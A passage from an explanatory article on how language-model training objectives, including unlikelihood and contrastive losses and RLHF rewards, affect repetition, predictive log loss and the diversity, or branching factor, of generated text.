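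The effect is surprising because the seeds had no connection with the examples, so the predictor with the lowest log loss on new text would ignore them. On the training examples, though, each seed identifies the text that follows it, so a network can lower its loss by using the seed. The benefit may therefore depend on a network fitting its training data more closely than an ideal predictor would. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the prompt contained both a random number and instructions for turning it into an answer.

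### Penalties for repetition

Older work changed the scoring rule in order to reduce repetition. The unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues adds this penalty to the log loss at each position:

−α Σ log(1 − *p*(*c*))

The sum runs over the tokens *c* that have already appeared in the text, except the actual next token. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty, which grows without limit as the probability of a wrong repeat approaches 1.

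The combined loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. Suppose only one word has appeared so far, and the true probability that it comes next is *q*. The loss is then lowest when the network gives that word a probability of *q* / (*q* + (1 + α)(1 − *q*)). If *q* is 30% and α is 1, this is about 18%. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore repeat words less often than its source does.

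A second version applies the penalty to text the network generates. The network continues a passage, and training lowers the probability of tokens in repeated sequences. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially. Human raters also preferred the resulting text, generated with beam search, to text that an ordinary network generated with top-p sampling.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a narrower change in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. Their contrastive loss pushes the score of the actual next token above the scores of the 60 tokens before it, and doesn't directly affect any other token. They added this to log loss and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with each method. The table shows how much the models repeated themselves under greedy decoding and their log loss on human text, converted from the paper's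 figures into bits per token.

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Log loss, 512-token passages | Log loss, 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 50.9% | 4.17 | 4.70 |
| Unlikelihood on single tokens | 33.9% | 4.24 | 4.73 |
| Unlikelihood on own text as well | 14.4% | 4.24 | 4.78 |
| Contrastive | 0.8% | 4.23 | 6.00 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

The contrastive loss made prediction only slightly worse on long passages, which fits Jiang and colleagues' description of the effect as minor, but it added 1.3 bits per token on short ones. The penalty also reduced their model's repetition of single words below the human rate, to 22% compared with 30%.

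A penalty on repetition should reduce repetition whatever the cause, so the reduction Welleck and colleagues got by changing the loss doesn't establish that log loss was to blame, as they argue. When Jiang and colleagues used top-p sampling, the model trained only on log loss repeated just 2.8% of four-token sequences, without any retraining. Most of the repetition in the first row of the table therefore depended on greedy decoding.

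### Log loss as a reward

Post-training with reinforcement learning changes the objective more, because the model learns from rewards for its own answers. *Diversity or Precision?* recasts log loss as a reward for a single step, which makes it easier to compare with reinforcement learning.

Suppose the author's next word is "mug", and the network gives it a probability of 0.2. Let the network draw one word, and give it a reward of 1/0.2, or 5, if it draws "mug" and nothing otherwise. A basic form of reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the slope of the drawn word's log-probability, multiplied by the reward. On average, the step is

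0.2 × 5 × the slope of log *p*("mug"),

which is exactly the step that log loss would take. The network rarely draws a word it considers unlikely, and the larger reward makes up for this.

The rewards in post-training usually lack this correction. A program that checks a sum gives a correct answer the same reward whatever probability the model assigned to it. In the tea example, a flat reward for matching the author's word would favour always writing "cup", like the improper scoring rule in the first section.

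The same happens with whole answers. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance, a flat reward for correctness favours always giving the first. A penalty for moving away from the earlier model limits this change. If that model gave the two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the constant in the earlier formula is 0.1, the first answer's ideal probability rises to about 92%. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model's output without giving it any preference for predictable text.

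### Predicting and acting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured how post-training affects a model's ability to predict text. They tested Llama 2 and OLMo base models, and versions that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with assistants. The RLHF models predicted all nine worse than the base models did, even the conversations, which resemble the material used in post-training.

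The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, using ordinary next-token prediction. The RLHF models still did worse. This shows that their predictive ability doesn't return easily, although longer training might restore it.

The RLHF models were much more confident about their own text than about human text. On their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

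Much of this confidence was in passages that recurred across answers. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, using sampling settings that gave the two kinds of model a similar variety of short phrases. For each prompt, the RLHF model's most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of its answers on average. Many answers also shared longer passages, word for word and in the same order, with different text between them. The base model's answers had no such structure.

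The researchers suggest that these passages work as an outline. They argue that a model acting towards a distant goal needs to rely on its own later actions, so it has to keep its text predictable to itself, whereas a model that predicts other people's text has to preserve all the uncertainty in it. On this view, a preference for predictable text would come from learning to act, and the conflict with prediction might be unavoidable.

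The measurements fit this idea, but a flat reward could also explain them, since it favours the best-scoring answer whether or not that answer involves planning. When a prompt asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time, it always chose A. This one-word answer left no long text to coordinate, so at least some of the narrowing must have a cause other than planning.

Post-training doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because it also changes the training text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps log loss but changes the examples, and in OLMo-2 this alone made the model less accurate when asked to choose at random. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a base model on the same questions, one with log loss on correct answers and the other with rewards for producing them. Sampling the correct answers from the base model would keep the two sets of training text similar.

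### How many continuations remain

Yang and colleagues measure the variety of a model's output by its branching factor, which is 2 to the power of the average entropy per token in bits. In the tea example, the entropy is 1.157 bits and the branching factor is 2.2, so the next word is as uncertain as an even choice among 2.2 words.

They compared matched base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, sampling 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news and stories. Post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value. At the start of an answer, it could drop tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion equally likely openings and the post-trained model about six. With so few plausible tokens left, changing the sampling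 settings makes little difference.

A base model's output can also narrow in this way without further training. When Yang and colleagues began the model's answer with a few words in an assistant's style, such as "Sure", its branching factor fell quickly. An accurate predictor should do this, because a conventional opening usually leads to a conventional reply. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards predictable text that the base model could already write. But post-training probably changes more than the opening, since Li and colleagues' RLHF models predicted human text worse even when given the text that came before.

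Base and post-trained models both tended to narrow further as they wrote. To find out why, the researchers replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. Yang (2026) reports a similar effect in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes this work. When models acted in an environment, unexpected feedback raised the branching factor of their next step, but by less in models with heavier post-training.
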